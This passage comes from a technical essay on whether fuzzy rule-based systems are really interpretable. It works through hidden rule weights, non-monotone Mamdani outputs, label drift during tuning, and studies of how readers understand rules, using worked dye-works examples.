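Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues point out that the shares together act as the rule weight. To extract readable rules, they follow the largest shares and write down the feature, label and class, but not the sizes of the shares.

The omission can change a decision. The shares depend on the softmax temperature, which controls how strongly the largest number dominates and is 0.1 in the experiments. If every chosen number is 0.3 higher than each of its competitors, the chosen label has a share of 0.91 among three labels, and the chosen feature has a share of 0.74 among the eight features of the diabetes data. Each condition multiplies the rule's hidden weight by the product of these two shares, about 0.67, so a rule with one condition has a hidden weight of 0.67 and a rule with three conditions has 0.31.

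Two of the printed diabetes rules differ in just this way. One gives "diabetic" if glucose is High, and the other gives "not diabetic" if the number of pregnancies is Medium, blood pressure is High and age is Medium. A patient could satisfy the second rule completely, have a glucose level that is High to degree 0.5, and fire no other rule. "Not diabetic" would then win by 1 to 0.5 under the printed rules, but "diabetic" would win by 0.34 to 0.31 once the hidden weights were applied. These numbers are invented, and the actual shares may be closer to 1, but a reader cannot check that from the printed rules alone.

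This training method sometimes repeats a condition within a rule, which has a similar effect because the product squares the condition's membership degree. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues compare this to a linguistic hedge, a modifier such as "very", which fuzzy logic commonly represents by squaring. A rule that contains "temperature is High" twice is therefore about very High temperature. With the engineer's sets, the repetition moves the boundary between this rule and one about Medium temperature from 120 to 121.2 °C. If the printed rule mentions the condition only once, the reader cannot tell that the boundary has moved.

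In the version with additive voting, each rule also has a score for every class. A rule that gives 0.7 to Faulty and 0.3 to Acceptable adds to both totals, so "THEN Faulty" describes it only partly.

### Rules that describe a trend

When the THEN parts are fuzzy sets over a number, the rules that fire together merge their conclusions, and the merged result may fit none of them. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2018), in *Mamdani Fuzzy Systems for Modelling and Simulation*, give the example of two rules:

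- IF X is approximately less than three THEN Y is greater than five
- IF X is approximately less than two THEN Y is about nine

If X is 1, both rules apply completely. A reader who takes both as true would conclude that Y is about nine, since nine is also greater than five. The Mamdani system returns 7.47. Merging keeps the highest degree at each value of Y. Because the broad set "greater than five" contains the narrow set "about nine", the "about nine" rule has no influence. Izquierdo and Izquierdo conclude that nobody can analyse a rule's effect separately from the rules that fire with it. They describe a Mamdani rule base as a list of alternatives joined by "or", whereas most readers would join the rules by "and".

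Even if the rules never assign a paler colour to more heat or more dye, the model's output can fall when either increases. *A linguistic fuzzy model with a monotone rule base is not always monotone* (Van Broekhoven and De Baets, 2005) states this result in its title. A small example for the dye works shows how it can happen. Temperature and concentration each have two labels, and each yield label stands for a single number to keep the sums short.

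| IF temperature is | and concentration is | THEN yield is |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low (10) |
| Low | High | Medium (20) |
| High | Low | High (30) |
| High | High | High (30) |

Suppose temperature stays High to degree 0.8 and Low to degree 0.2 while concentration rises from fully Low to fully High. Under the product, with merging by the maximum and the centre of gravity, the model calculates

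- concentration fully Low: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26
- concentration halfway: (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 30)/0.6 = 25
- concentration fully High: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 28

More dye first lowers the predicted yield and then raises it, although no rule specifies a decrease. At the halfway point, both rules for High yield fire at 0.4, but the model takes the maximum of their strengths and so counts High only once. It counts both Low and Medium because they are different conclusions. If the model added the strengths instead, the predicted yield would rise steadily from 26 to 27 to 28.

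This rule base jumps from Low to High yield between its first and third rules, skipping Medium. Van Broekhoven (2007), in *Monotonicity aspects of linguistic fuzzy models*, calls a rule base smooth if it has no such jumps, meaning that any two rules that differ in only one input, and have neighbouring labels for it, have the same or neighbouring conclusions. Van Broekhoven's results for Mamdani's procedure with two inputs, ordered labels and strong partitions of trapezoids are as follows.

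| "And" | Final number | Any monotone rule base | Smooth monotone rule base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Centre of gravity | no guarantee | guaranteed |
| Product | Mean of maxima | guaranteed for some output partitions | guaranteed |
| Minimum | Mean of maxima | no guarantee | guaranteed |
| Minimum | Centre of gravity | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Some of the guarantees require an additional interpolation procedure if the output sets have different shapes. The combination in the last row, which many people regard as the standard Mamdani system, can go wrong even with a single input. Suppose Low and Medium temperature both lead to Low yield, a trapezoid with membership 1 up to 10 that falls to 0 at 20. At 100 °C and at 110 °C the model returns 7.8. At 105 °C both rules fire at 0.5, which clips the trapezoid and moves its centre of gravity to the right, so the model returns 8.8. The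 predicted yield therefore falls between 105 and 110 °C, although both rules have the same conclusion.

In the abstract of a later article, *Only smooth rule bases can generate monotone Mamdani-Assilian models*, Van Broekhoven and De Baets warn that ordered labels and monotone rules are not enough to guarantee a monotone system. Monotonicity also depends on the operators and the output sets, which do not appear in the rules.

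A classifier with ordered classes, such as Pale, Medium and Dark, can avoid the problem. If it uses strong partitions, has one unweighted rule for every combination of labels, and takes its class from the winning rule, then that rule names the best-fitting label for each input, as in the long list for the dye works. As an input rises, its best-fitting label can only move up. So if the rules never give a higher label a lower class, the class can't move down, except through arbitrary choices in ties.

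### Designs in which the rules match the output

Designers can also choose the calculation to match what readers expect of the rules. Izquierdo and Izquierdo describe systems that treat each rule as a logical implication, so the output must satisfy each THEN part at least to the degree that the input satisfies its IF part. In their example, such a system would return 9. Each additional rule narrows the range of permitted outputs, as a reader would expect. But the rules may permit many outputs or none, so the system still needs a method outside the rules for choosing a single number.

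Van Broekhoven developed an inference procedure that uses the modifiers "at least" and "at most". With two inputs and a smooth monotone rule base, it guarantees a monotone output for certain combinations of operators. This restores agreement between the rules and the output on the direction of an effect, though not necessarily on its size.

A recent classifier for medical images obtains its rules from the same numbers that determine its decisions. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, divide each endoscopy image into 196 patches and use an existing neural network to convert each patch into a list of numbers. They group these lists to find typical patches, called prototypes, of normal and abnormal tissue. For a new patch, they calculate its similarity to each prototype on a scale from 0 to 1 and describe it as Low, Medium or High. The evidence for a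 class is the average, over the prototypes of that class, of

similarity × membership degree of the best-fitting label

and the class with more evidence wins. The rules record which labels occur together in the training patches, and keep only the most important conditions. On one data set this produced 35 rules with no more than six conditions each. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that scoring these rules reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly. A doctor can also look at the prototypes, because each condition refers to an actual piece of tissue.

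The agreement holds for the calculation, but a person who reads only the labels may still predict the wrong class. Suppose there is one prototype per class, and Medium and High similarity are triangles that peak at 0.5 and 0.9, each falling to 0 at the other's peak. A patch has a similarity of 0.65 to the abnormal prototype and 0.5 to the normal one, so both similarities are labeled Medium. The evidence for each class is the similarity multiplied by its membership in Medium, which gives 0.65 × 0.625 ≈ 0.41 for abnormal and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for normal. The classifier therefore calls the patch normal, although it resembles the abnormal prototype more. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis intend the formula to give less influence to similarities that fit no label well, but it can also make a greater similarity count as weaker evidence, which a reader can't see when both labels are Medium.

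The rules also apply to patches rather than whole images. The classifier calls an image abnormal if at least half of its patches are abnormal, and no single rule describes this vote. With a neural network trained on endoscopy images, the method separated normal from abnormal images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 on one data set, against 0.83 for two conventional classifiers that used the same network. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. On a second data set, all three scored 0.99. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis have not yet tested how well clinicians understand the rules.

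## What training does to the labels

The engineer defined High to cover baths above 115 °C. An algorithm that fits a rule base to data may set a different threshold, but the printed rule will still use the label High. How much the label's meaning can change depends on whether the algorithm may adjust only the rules, the fuzzy sets that all the rules share, or separate fuzzy sets for each rule.

### One set per word or one set per rule

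When all the rules share one partition, High temperature means the same in each rule. In an approximative rule base, where every rule has its own sets, High might be (115, 125, 140, 140) in one rule and (105, 112, 140, 140) in another. A bath at 113 °C is not High at all in the first rule and fully High in the second.

Some learning methods produce too many sets to name. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (2008) describes a method that builds a candidate rule from every training case and then keeps the most useful ones. In its original form, the method places a bell-shaped set on every distinct value of every feature, so a sample of 106 cases can give one feature up to 106 sets, many of them nearly identical. The bell shape also makes coverage look better than it is. The curve never reaches 0, so every value belongs to every set to some degree,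 but values can be left without any set once the designer ignores very small degrees.

If each rule has its own fuzzy sets, every new rule can add a new meaning for each feature it mentions. Thirty rules that each mention four features may need 120 sets.

### Fixed sets and learned rules

The safest way to preserve the labels' meanings is to keep their fuzzy sets fixed during training. Chen (2017), in *Induction of Accurate and Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, treats fixed, predefined sets as necessary for semantic interpretability and lets the algorithms learn everything else. One of Chen's methods adjusts only the rule weights. Another starts from crisp rules learned by a conventional algorithm, translates their thresholds into the existing labels, and then searches for the best selection of rules and conditions. A threshold such as "above 119 °C" might become "High", although membership in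 the engineer's High exceeds membership in Medium only from 120 °C. The translation makes the rule less precise but doesn't change what "High" means.

Fixed sets may not come from an expert. In a case study on ranking academic journals, Chen formed them by clustering the data. Fixing the sets guarantees that learning the rules will not change them, but not that they were right to begin with.

The gradient-trained classifier of Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues also keeps its sets, the percentile trapezoids, fixed. Gradient descent changes a model's numbers in small steps that reduce its error, which suits continuous quantities such as the corners of a trapezoid. Choosing between Low and High is not continuous, so the classifier makes the choice through the competing numbers behind its hidden weights:

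1. For each feature, each rule settles on the label with the largest number.
2. The features then compete in the same way for the rule's places for conditions, of which there are three in the main experiments.
3. Each place can also remain empty. Two further numbers decide whether the condition counts or the program replaces its degree by 1, which leaves the product unchanged.

Each rule first gets one label per feature, so it can never contain a contradiction such as "age is Low and age is Medium".

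The choice of label is hard to train because a label that isn't selected has no effect on the output. A small change in its number doesn't change the error, so gradient descent doesn't adjust it. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues tried several remedies, one of which lets the other labels contribute during training. With three labels, the selected label receives the share 1/(1 + 2β) and each of the others receives β/(1 + 2β). At β = 1 all three count equally, at β = 0.1 the shares are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and at β = 0 only the selected label counts. Training can start with β at 1 and lower it to 0, so that a rule begins with a blend of Low, Medium and High and ends with a single label.

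Another remedy adds a small multiple of the sum of the conditions' degrees to each rule's strength, because a product of several small degrees provides almost no information for learning. This addition also fades to 0 by the end of training. It mattered more than the other remedies, raising average accuracy from 73.52% to 76.90% in otherwise identical settings. Both aids are gone before anyone uses the classifier, so the final rules contain neither.

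Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues could have trained the trapezoids too, since the membership function has a slope everywhere except at its four corners. They kept the trapezoids fixed because training would not guarantee that a lower value always has a lower degree of High. This seems to have reduced accuracy little on average, as the neural network given only the label memberships was about as accurate as the one given the measurements.

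### Moving the sets by evolution

Tuning methods start from a complete rule base and adjust its sets to reduce the error. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, do this for Mamdani models with a numerical output. They start with three or five evenly spaced triangles per feature and use an existing algorithm to derive rules from the data. An evolutionary algorithm then moves the corners of the triangles and deletes rules. When it combines two candidate rule bases, it keeps or drops each rule by following the parent whose sets for that rule are more similar to the new ones, because a rule that is useful under one meaning of High may be useless under another.

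Gacto and colleagues limit the changes to the triangles by letting each corner move at most half the distance to the next corner. Suppose the dye works uses triangles for temperature with peaks at 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 °C, named Very low, Low, Medium, High and Very high. The Medium triangle then has its corners at 100, 110 and 120 °C. Its left corner must stay between 95 and 105 °C, its peak between 105 and 115 °C, and its right corner between 115 and 125 °C.

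These limits guarantee that every set keeps a peak of 1 and a convex shape, and that the peaks never swap places, but they guarantee little else. Low and Medium can both become (95, 105, 115), so the two labels name the same set. Or Low can become (90, 100, 105) and Medium (105, 110, 120), so no label covers a bath at exactly 105 °C.

Gacto and colleagues therefore also measure how much each label has changed. If tuning turns the triangle (a, b, c) into (a′, b′, c′), the three measures are

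- displacement: δ = 1 − |b − b′|/I, where I is half the length of the interval in which the peak may move
- change of shape: γ = min(r, r′)/max(r, r′), where r = (b − a)/(c − b) compares the left side of the triangle with the right side
- area similarity: ρ = min(A, A′)/max(A, A′), where A is the area of the triangle

Each measure takes the value for its worst label, and the index combines them:

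GM3M = (δ × γ × ρ)^(1/3)

The index is 1 if nothing has changed and 0 if a peak has moved as far as the limits allow. Suppose tuning changes Medium from (100, 110, 120) to (104, 113, 120) and leaves the other labels unchanged.

- The peak has moved by 3 °C out of a possible 5, so δ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
- The sides were equal, so r = 1. They are now 9 and 7 °C long, so r′ = 1.29 and γ = 1/1.29 ≈ 0.78.
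- The area falls from 10 to 8, so ρ = 0.8.

GM3M is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.78 × 0.8, or about 0.63. For a reader, the change matters most on the cooler side. A bath at 105 °C used to be Medium to degree 0.5 and is now Medium to degree 0.11, so the rules about Medium hardly apply to it. Near 106.8 °C, the best-fitting label has a degree of only 0.32. The partition is also no longer strong, because the degrees at 110 °C add up to 0.67.

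GM3M does not measure such gaps, because it compares each label only with its original version and not with neighbouring labels. The pair of triangles that left 105 °C uncovered scores 0.72 because the peaks stayed in place, while the smaller change to Medium scores 0.63 and left no value uncovered. A designer needs both absolute measures, such as coverage, and relative ones, which compare the sets with definitions the user has already accepted. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera made this distinction in their 2011 overview.

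A gentler form of tuning moves the whole triangle without changing its width. The 2011 overview lists one such method, lateral tuning, published in 2007 by Alcalá, Alcalá-Fdez and Herrera. The algorithm learns a single number α instead of three corners. This number lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and gives the displacement as a fraction of the distance between neighbouring peaks. With α = 0.3, Medium becomes (103, 113, 123). Since γ and ρ stay at 1, GM3M is the cube root of 1 − 2 × 0.3, about 0.74, compared with 0.63 for the reshaped triangle whose peak moved equally far. Neighbouring labels that move apart can still leave a gap.

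Tuning can reduce the error while largely preserving the meaning of the labels. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera compared tuning for accuracy alone with tuning for both accuracy and GM3M on nine data sets. The most accurate rule bases from the two-goal search had significantly lower test errors, and higher GM3M values, than those tuned for accuracy alone. They attribute this to the two-goal search better exploring the very large space of possible sets. In one example, the solution that changed the labels least had a GM3M near 1 and still reduced the initial rule base's test error by about 37%.

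Galende and colleagues later extended GM3M to other shapes of fuzzy set and to "scatter" models, in which the rules have separate sets.

### Gradient tuning and overlapping sets

ANFIS, the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system that Jang introduced in 1993, is a Takagi-Sugeno model, so its THEN parts contain formulas or constants. In each round of training, the program calculates the best THEN parts by least squares, then shifts the centres and widths of the fuzzy sets by gradient descent to reduce the error. This procedure does not depend on the labels, so it can move two sets almost on top of each other if that improves the predictions.

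Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, measured how close they come. They trained ANFIS with five rules on nine data sets, scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1. Each rule has its own set for each feature. To compare neighbouring sets with centres c₁ and c₂ and widths σ₁ and σ₂, they used the distance

D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

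For plain ANFIS, the average distance was between 0.08 and 0.16. On data from a power plant it was 0.11, so the centres were on average at most 0.11 apart. Two bell-shaped sets with centres 0.11 apart and standard deviations of 0.25 cross at degree 0.98, whereas neighbours in a strong partition cross at 0.5. On the dye works' scale from 80 to 140 °C, the centres of five such labels would lie within about 26 °C of one another, and a bath that fits one label would fit the next almost equally well.

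Part of the overlap arises before training. Khaled and colleagues tried six starting widths on the power plant data, using thirty rules. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) sets, a width of 0.25 gave an R² of 0.94, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. With a width of 0.0625, R² fell to −3.94. Designers therefore usually start with wide sets, which overlap heavily. Khaled and colleagues replaced the Gaussian by the Cauchy function,

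μ(x) = 1/(1 + ((x − c)/γ)²)

where γ is the width. It falls off much more slowly, so even narrow sets keep every rule slightly active, and R² stayed at about 0.94 for all six widths. The cost to the reader is that the coldest bath is always High to some small degree.

### Training the distance between labels

The model that Khaled and colleagues propose, X-ANFIS, treats the separation of the sets as a second goal. A common way to pursue two goals is to add them up with weights, but it requires a good choice of weights and can miss some of the best compromises. X-ANFIS alternates between the goals instead. Every round of training has three passes:

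1. The program calculates the membership degrees and the best constants for the THEN parts.
2. It moves the centres and widths of the sets to reduce the prediction error.
3. It moves the centres so that the distance D between neighbouring sets comes closer to a target, which Khaled and colleagues chose between 0.4 and 0.5.

The widths stay fixed during the last pass because the program could otherwise meet the target by changing them and leaving values uncovered. Training stops when prediction error on separate validation data no longer improves.

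| Data set | ANFIS: R² | ANFIS: D | X-ANFIS: R² | X-ANFIS: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals by day | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals by hour | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Power plant | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
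| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Steel industry | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The average R² fell only from 0.77 to 0.75, and most of the drop came from the airfoil data. The weighted sum did much worse. On the power plant data, Khaled and colleagues trained 500 models with different weights, and D rose above 0.25 only in models with an R² below 0.8.

A distance of 0.50 may not make the labels distinct, because D combines the gap between the centres with the difference between the widths. Khaled and colleagues keep the centres between 0 and 1, so the four gaps between five centres average at most 0.25. If the centres are evenly spaced, neighbouring widths must differ by about 0.43 for D to reach 0.5. For example, Medium could have its centre at 0.5 and a width of 0.48, and High its centre at 0.75 and a width of 0.05. This pair reaches the target, but at 0.75, where membership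 in High is 1, membership in Medium is still 0.79. At the top of the scale, membership is 0.48 in Medium and only 0.04 in High.

Khaled and colleagues show almost evenly spaced curves from a model with ten rules and report a distance D of about 0.50 for it. But ten centres between 0 and 1 are at most 0.11 apart on average, so the spacing cannot account for that number. To name the sets of such a model, it is better to look at the curves than at D.

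Khaled and colleagues also found that fifty rules could not have clearly separate sets without leaving gaps or losing coherent meanings. When each rule has its own sets, the clarity of the labels therefore depends partly on the number of rules. The researchers plan to extend the method to Mamdani systems.

### Order by construction

Another way to protect the labels is to describe the sets by numbers that cannot express a disordered partition. The fuzzy tree learner that Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues published in December 2025 does this for three trapezoids, Low (a₁, b₁, c₁, d₁), Medium (a₂, b₂, c₂, d₂) and High (a₃, b₃, c₃, d₃). It arranges the twelve corners in the order

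a₁, b₁, c₁, a₂, d₁, b₂, c₂, a₃, d₂, b₃, c₃, d₃

and stores each corner after the first as a positive increment, the distance from the corner before it. Whatever increments the search tries, adding them up gives corners in this order, and the program then stretches the result to fit the feature's range.

Because of the order of the corners, full membership in Low ends before Medium begins, Medium begins before Low ends, and Low ends before full membership in Medium begins. The same holds for Medium and High. No value can therefore belong to more than two labels, and the flat tops stay in the order Low, Medium, High.

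The degrees also never add up to more than 1. Between c₁ and b₂, a straight line falling from 1 to 0 and another rising from 0 to 1 always add up to 1. Low ends at or before b₂, so its degree never exceeds the falling line, and Medium begins at or after c₁, so its degree never exceeds the rising line.

A bath's degrees in all the labels can sum to well below 1. If Low is full up to 100 °C and ends at 106 °C, and Medium begins at 104 °C and is full from 110 °C, a bath at 105 °C has degree 0.17 in each. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues list full coverage among the guarantees, but here it holds only in the sense that some label has a degree above 0. If the increment between a₁ and b₁ is positive, even the coldest bath has degree 0 in Low.

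The percentile trapezoids printed in the article as the starting point don't fit this encoding, because Medium reaches 1 before Low falls to 0. Ex-Fuzzy's default trapezoids do fit it. If the experiments used the printed version, tuning must have changed the shape of the partition as well as its position.

### Where the tree learner puts the words

The program tunes the sets of each feature separately, before it learns any rules. It looks for the partition with the highest separability index,

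SI = sum over labels and classes of (M_vc)²/M_v

where M_vc adds up the degrees of label v over the training cases of class c, and M_v adds them up over all cases. The index is high when each label applies mostly to cases of a single class. The search changes one number at a time, in steps of 10%, then 5%, then 2% of the feature's range, and keeps every change that raises the index. This takes 30 to 84 evaluations per feature.

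The index improves with the kind of drift that a reader cannot see. Suppose the dye works has 100 batches. The 60 dyed below 106 °C are acceptable, and the other 40 are faulty, 20 of them dyed between 106 and 120 °C and 20 above 120 °C. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the partition has two ordinary intervals, Low and High.

- With the border at 120 °C, Low contains 60 acceptable and 20 faulty batches, and High contains 20 faulty ones. SI = (60² + 20²)/80 + 20²/20 = 70.
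- With the border at 106 °C, Low contains only acceptable batches and High only faulty ones. SI = 60²/60 + 40²/40 = 100.

The search would choose 106 °C. High would then mean "hot enough to cause faults", and the rule "IF temperature is High THEN Faulty" would be accurate largely because the program had defined High to fit it. An engineer who thinks of 110 °C as a moderate temperature would not expect the rule to cover it.

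On ten data sets, tuning raised the average accuracy of the tree learner from 76.92% to 79.67%. Most of the gain came from the Ring data, an artificial problem with 7,400 cases and 20 features, where accuracy rose from 59.86% to 83.70%. Without Ring, the average gain was 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose on four other data sets, stayed the same on three, and fell on two, by 1.7 points on skin disease data and 0.4 points on credit data.

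On two of the three unchanged data sets, the tree probably assigned every patient to the larger class both before and after tuning, so the labels hardly mattered. Its score of 65.10% on the diabetes data equals the share of healthy patients, 500 of 768, and its 65.37% on the heart disease data equals the share of the larger class, 302 of 462. This explanation is simpler than that of Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, who think that the percentile sets already suited all three data sets.

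The Ring data show why moving the sets can help so much. One class forms a dense cluster inside the other, which is spread about twice as widely. On any single feature, roughly the middle two thirds of the values favour the inner class. With percentile sets, Medium is the best-fitting label for less than half of the values, so many values that favour the inner class are labelled Low or High. The article reports no tuned trapezoids for Ring, but a useful Medium would have to be much wider, and Low and High would have to shrink to the extremes. This shift misleads no one in an artificial problem, where nobody has a prior idea of what Medium means. In a hospital, the same shift could label as Medium a value that doctors regard as high.

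In the same comparison, the gradient-trained classifier scored 84.41% on Ring without changing its percentile sets. Improving the rules can sometimes work as well as redefining the labels.

### Sets derived from an order of words

Tuning methods start with fuzzy sets and try to keep them worthy of their names. Hedge algebras, which Nguyen Cat Ho and colleagues introduced in 1990, start with the words. From the two basic words "low" and "high", hedges such as "very" and "less" generate an ordered vocabulary:

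very low < low < less low < neutral < less high < high < very high

The words also differ in how general they are, since "low" is more general than "very low". Pham, Hoang and Nguyen (2022), in *Computational Semantic Representation Guarantees Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Based Classifier*, construct trapezoids that preserve both the order of the words and their generality. If one word comes before another, the flat top of its trapezoid also comes first. If one word is more general than another, the base of its trapezoid contains the base of the other. Earlier designs based on hedge algebras preserved order but not generality. Pham and colleagues take their standard from the logician Alfred Tarski, who called one theory interpretable in another if a translation preserves what can be proved. Like Bodenhofer and Bauer, they require the sets to mirror relations between words.

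Training adjusts only a few numbers per feature, such as the share of the scale that "low" occupies and how "very" and "less" divide that share. A search algorithm looks for the best values within fixed limits, and any values within those limits keep the fuzzy sets in order. The classifier then selects weighted rules with at most three conditions, and the winning rule determines the class.

On 23 data sets, the new fuzzy sets averaged 83.05% accuracy, compared with 82.67% for the earlier hedge-algebra design. They did better on 18, equally well on two and worse on three. The average size, measured as rules times conditions, was about the same (110 and 115). Two classifiers built from conventional fuzzy sets scored about 2.4 and 2.5 points lower and were larger. Preserving the relation between general and specific words therefore didn't reduce average accuracy.

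The guarantee has limits even as a statement about words. If the flat top of "very low" lies before that of "low", a value that is fully very low is not fully low. Most people would say that anything very low is also low. The common fuzzy definition of "very" is consistent with this, because it squares the degree, and the square of a degree is never larger than the degree itself. With two hedges and expressions of up to three words, a feature can also have 17 labels, including "very less low", well above the maximum of nine that Alonso and colleagues allow.

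The position of the words on the scale is even less certain. Pham and colleagues let "low" cover anywhere from 20% to 70% of the scale. For dye baths from 80 to 140 °C, "low" could end at about 92 °C or at about 122 °C, and the words would stay in the same order either way.

### What a constraint can refer to

A program can enforce order, convexity and limits on overlap during training or through a suitable encoding, but these conditions don't tie a label to ordinary usage. The prediction error and the separability index contain no information about how people use the words, so in these methods that information can enter only through the initial sets. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera start from evenly spaced triangles in their experiments but recommend that an expert supply the initial sets where possible. Limits on movement and a high GM3M keep the tuned sets close to the initial ones, so the labels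 stay close to ordinary usage if the expert's sets match it, and close to percentiles if the initial sets came from percentiles.

The limits also depend on the number of labels. With peaks 10 °C apart, a peak can move by up to 5 °C, and with peaks 20 °C apart, by up to 10 °C. In both cases it can reach the point where the two neighbouring words applied equally well in the original partition, which is a large shift for a reader who relies on the original meaning.

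A designer can often avoid the problem by changing the rules instead of the labels. If faults begin at 106 °C, the dye works can keep its five evenly spaced triangles and write "IF temperature is at least Medium THEN Faulty". Low and Medium cross at 105 °C, so the rule misclassifies only batches between 105 and 106 °C, and High still means what the engineer thinks it means.

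## Whether readers understand the rules

Even if the fuzzy set for High stays where the engineer put it, other people at the dye works may not understand the rules. They may have a different idea of High, or lose track of how the rules combine. Hüllermeier calls the interpretability of fuzzy models learned from data a myth, while conceding that experts can understand small models they wrote themselves and that fuzzy logic may help to build readable models. But researchers assume that rules are easier to understand than formulas, which is hard to check without an objective measure of interpretability. In Hüllermeier's view, the models that current methods produce are "not at all more interpretable than any other type of model", and often less so.

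Hüllermeier offers reasons for this view but no experiments, and fuzzy researchers had already conceded some of them. Alonso and colleagues had written that algorithms guided by accuracy often produce unintelligible models, which lose the main advantage of fuzzy logic and are no easier to interpret than neural networks. The editorial *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* describes a misleading belief, widespread even among fuzzy researchers, that fuzzy systems are interpretable however people design them. The disagreement is mainly about whether careful design can solve these problems.

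### Many rules at once

Hüllermeier accepts that a single rule can be clear, but each rule covers only a small region of the possible cases. An accurate model therefore usually needs many rules, and their number grows almost exponentially with the number of features. The rules also interact, often through weights and complicated voting schemes, so the rule base as a whole is hard to understand. Hüllermeier notes that large decision trees have the same problem.

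One response is to keep the list short. The compact classifier of Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues needed only about 14 rules with two conditions each, although it was less accurate than an ordinary decision tree. But rules in a short list interact too, as in the vehicle example, where eight rules had 686 crisp equivalents. In *FINGRAMS*, Pancho and colleagues (2013) therefore draw the rules as a network, with links between rules that fire together, so that an expert can see which rules to read as a group.

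In *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems* (2021), Jerry Mendel and Piero Bonissone argue that it is not valid to explain the output of a Mamdani system with IF-THEN rules. Instead, they select a small subset of the rules and tell the user that the conditions of these rules are "symptomatic" of the output.

For the dye bath at 118 °C, the model returned a yield of about 23.3. One of the two active rules had Medium yield as its conclusion and the other had High yield, so neither rule alone explains the number. Under Mendel and Bonissone's proposal, the user would learn that Medium and High temperature together are symptomatic of a yield of about 23. This is more accurate than quoting one rule, but harder to apply to the next bath. The proposal is less necessary for classifiers in which a single winning rule decides the class, although that rule wins only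 because the others fire less strongly.

### Sets without a natural name

Hüllermeier also doubts that people can find meaningful labels for sets that a program has fitted to data. The program adjusts the sets to make accurate predictions, and the data are a random sample that may contain outliers. Suppose a program spreads three triangles evenly over the temperatures in the dye works' records, with peaks at 80, 110 and 140 °C. If someone mistypes 140 as 240, the peaks move to 80, 160 and 240 °C. A bath at 140 °C then goes from fully High to Medium with degree 0.75, and no real bath is High to any degree. This error affects percentile sets less, because one wrong value barely moves the 80th percentile.

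Designers can avoid the problem by keeping an expert's sets or limiting how far training may move them, or they can name the sets after training. *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* (Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2022) describes rules whose sets have only technical names such as "MF0". A program replaces these names with suitable words from a predefined vocabulary. The text then reads naturally, but the classifier still calculates with its own sets, which the words may fit badly. *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems* (Stepin, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns that labels without a grounding in meaning can undermine explanations.

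### Showing the model to its users

Hüllermeier complains that researchers rarely discuss how to present a finished model. Showing users all the membership functions may overwhelm them with technical detail, but if they see only the words, they have to rely on the labels being right.

Programs can now describe each decision in a sentence or two. Fernández, Gámez and colleagues, in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations* (2024), do this for a fuzzy decision tree, in which every path from the root to a leaf is a fuzzy rule. Their tree sorts beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength. To illustrate the method, they suppose that two rules explain why a beer is a stout:

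- IF colour is Brown and strength is Standard THEN stout
- IF colour is Black and strength is Session THEN stout

"Session" is the label for the weakest beers. The program merges the two rules into one sentence, explaining that the beer is a stout because it has a "Brown/Black color and a Session/Standard Strength". This sentence is easier to read than the rules, but a reader could take it to include a brown beer of Session strength, which neither rule covers. In the summaries that Fernández and colleagues give their readers, brown colour and Session strength are typical of porter, a different style.

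Giving the numbers that define the fuzzy sets helps readers only if those numbers are correct. In the article's list, membership in Very high strength peaks at 7.875% alcohol and falls to 0 at 13.6%, the top of the scale. This must be a misprint, because the sets should form a strong partition, and as printed the strongest beer would have no label.

Some designers now supplement the rules with separate explanation methods. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) does this so that both the designer and the end user can interpret the model.

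### Readers who did not write the rules

Hüllermeier's remaining objection is that people who read a learned model did not write it, so it may not resemble anything they have in mind. Alonso and colleagues answer that if the rule base is interpretable, experts can partly take on the author's role by correcting the rules and redefining the sets behind the labels. Any inconsistencies they find may result from misleading data or overfitting.

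Alonso and colleagues also consider trust the most important reason for using interpretable fuzzy models, since such models can convince end users that they are reliable. But a model can convince people without being reliable. A reader who spots errors and one who feels reassured may both call a model interpretable, and researchers can distinguish them only by studying readers. They also need to check whether readers agree on what the words mean.

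### What people mean by a word

Hüllermeier doubts that different users will interpret a label in the same way, even if the label suits the fuzzy set. Mendel has long argued that words mean different things to different people. In *Encoding Words Into Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Sets Using an Interval Approach*, Liu and Mendel (2008) asked 28 people to give the end points, on a scale from 0 to 10, of the interval they associated with each of 32 expressions for amounts, such as "tiny", "some" and "huge amount".

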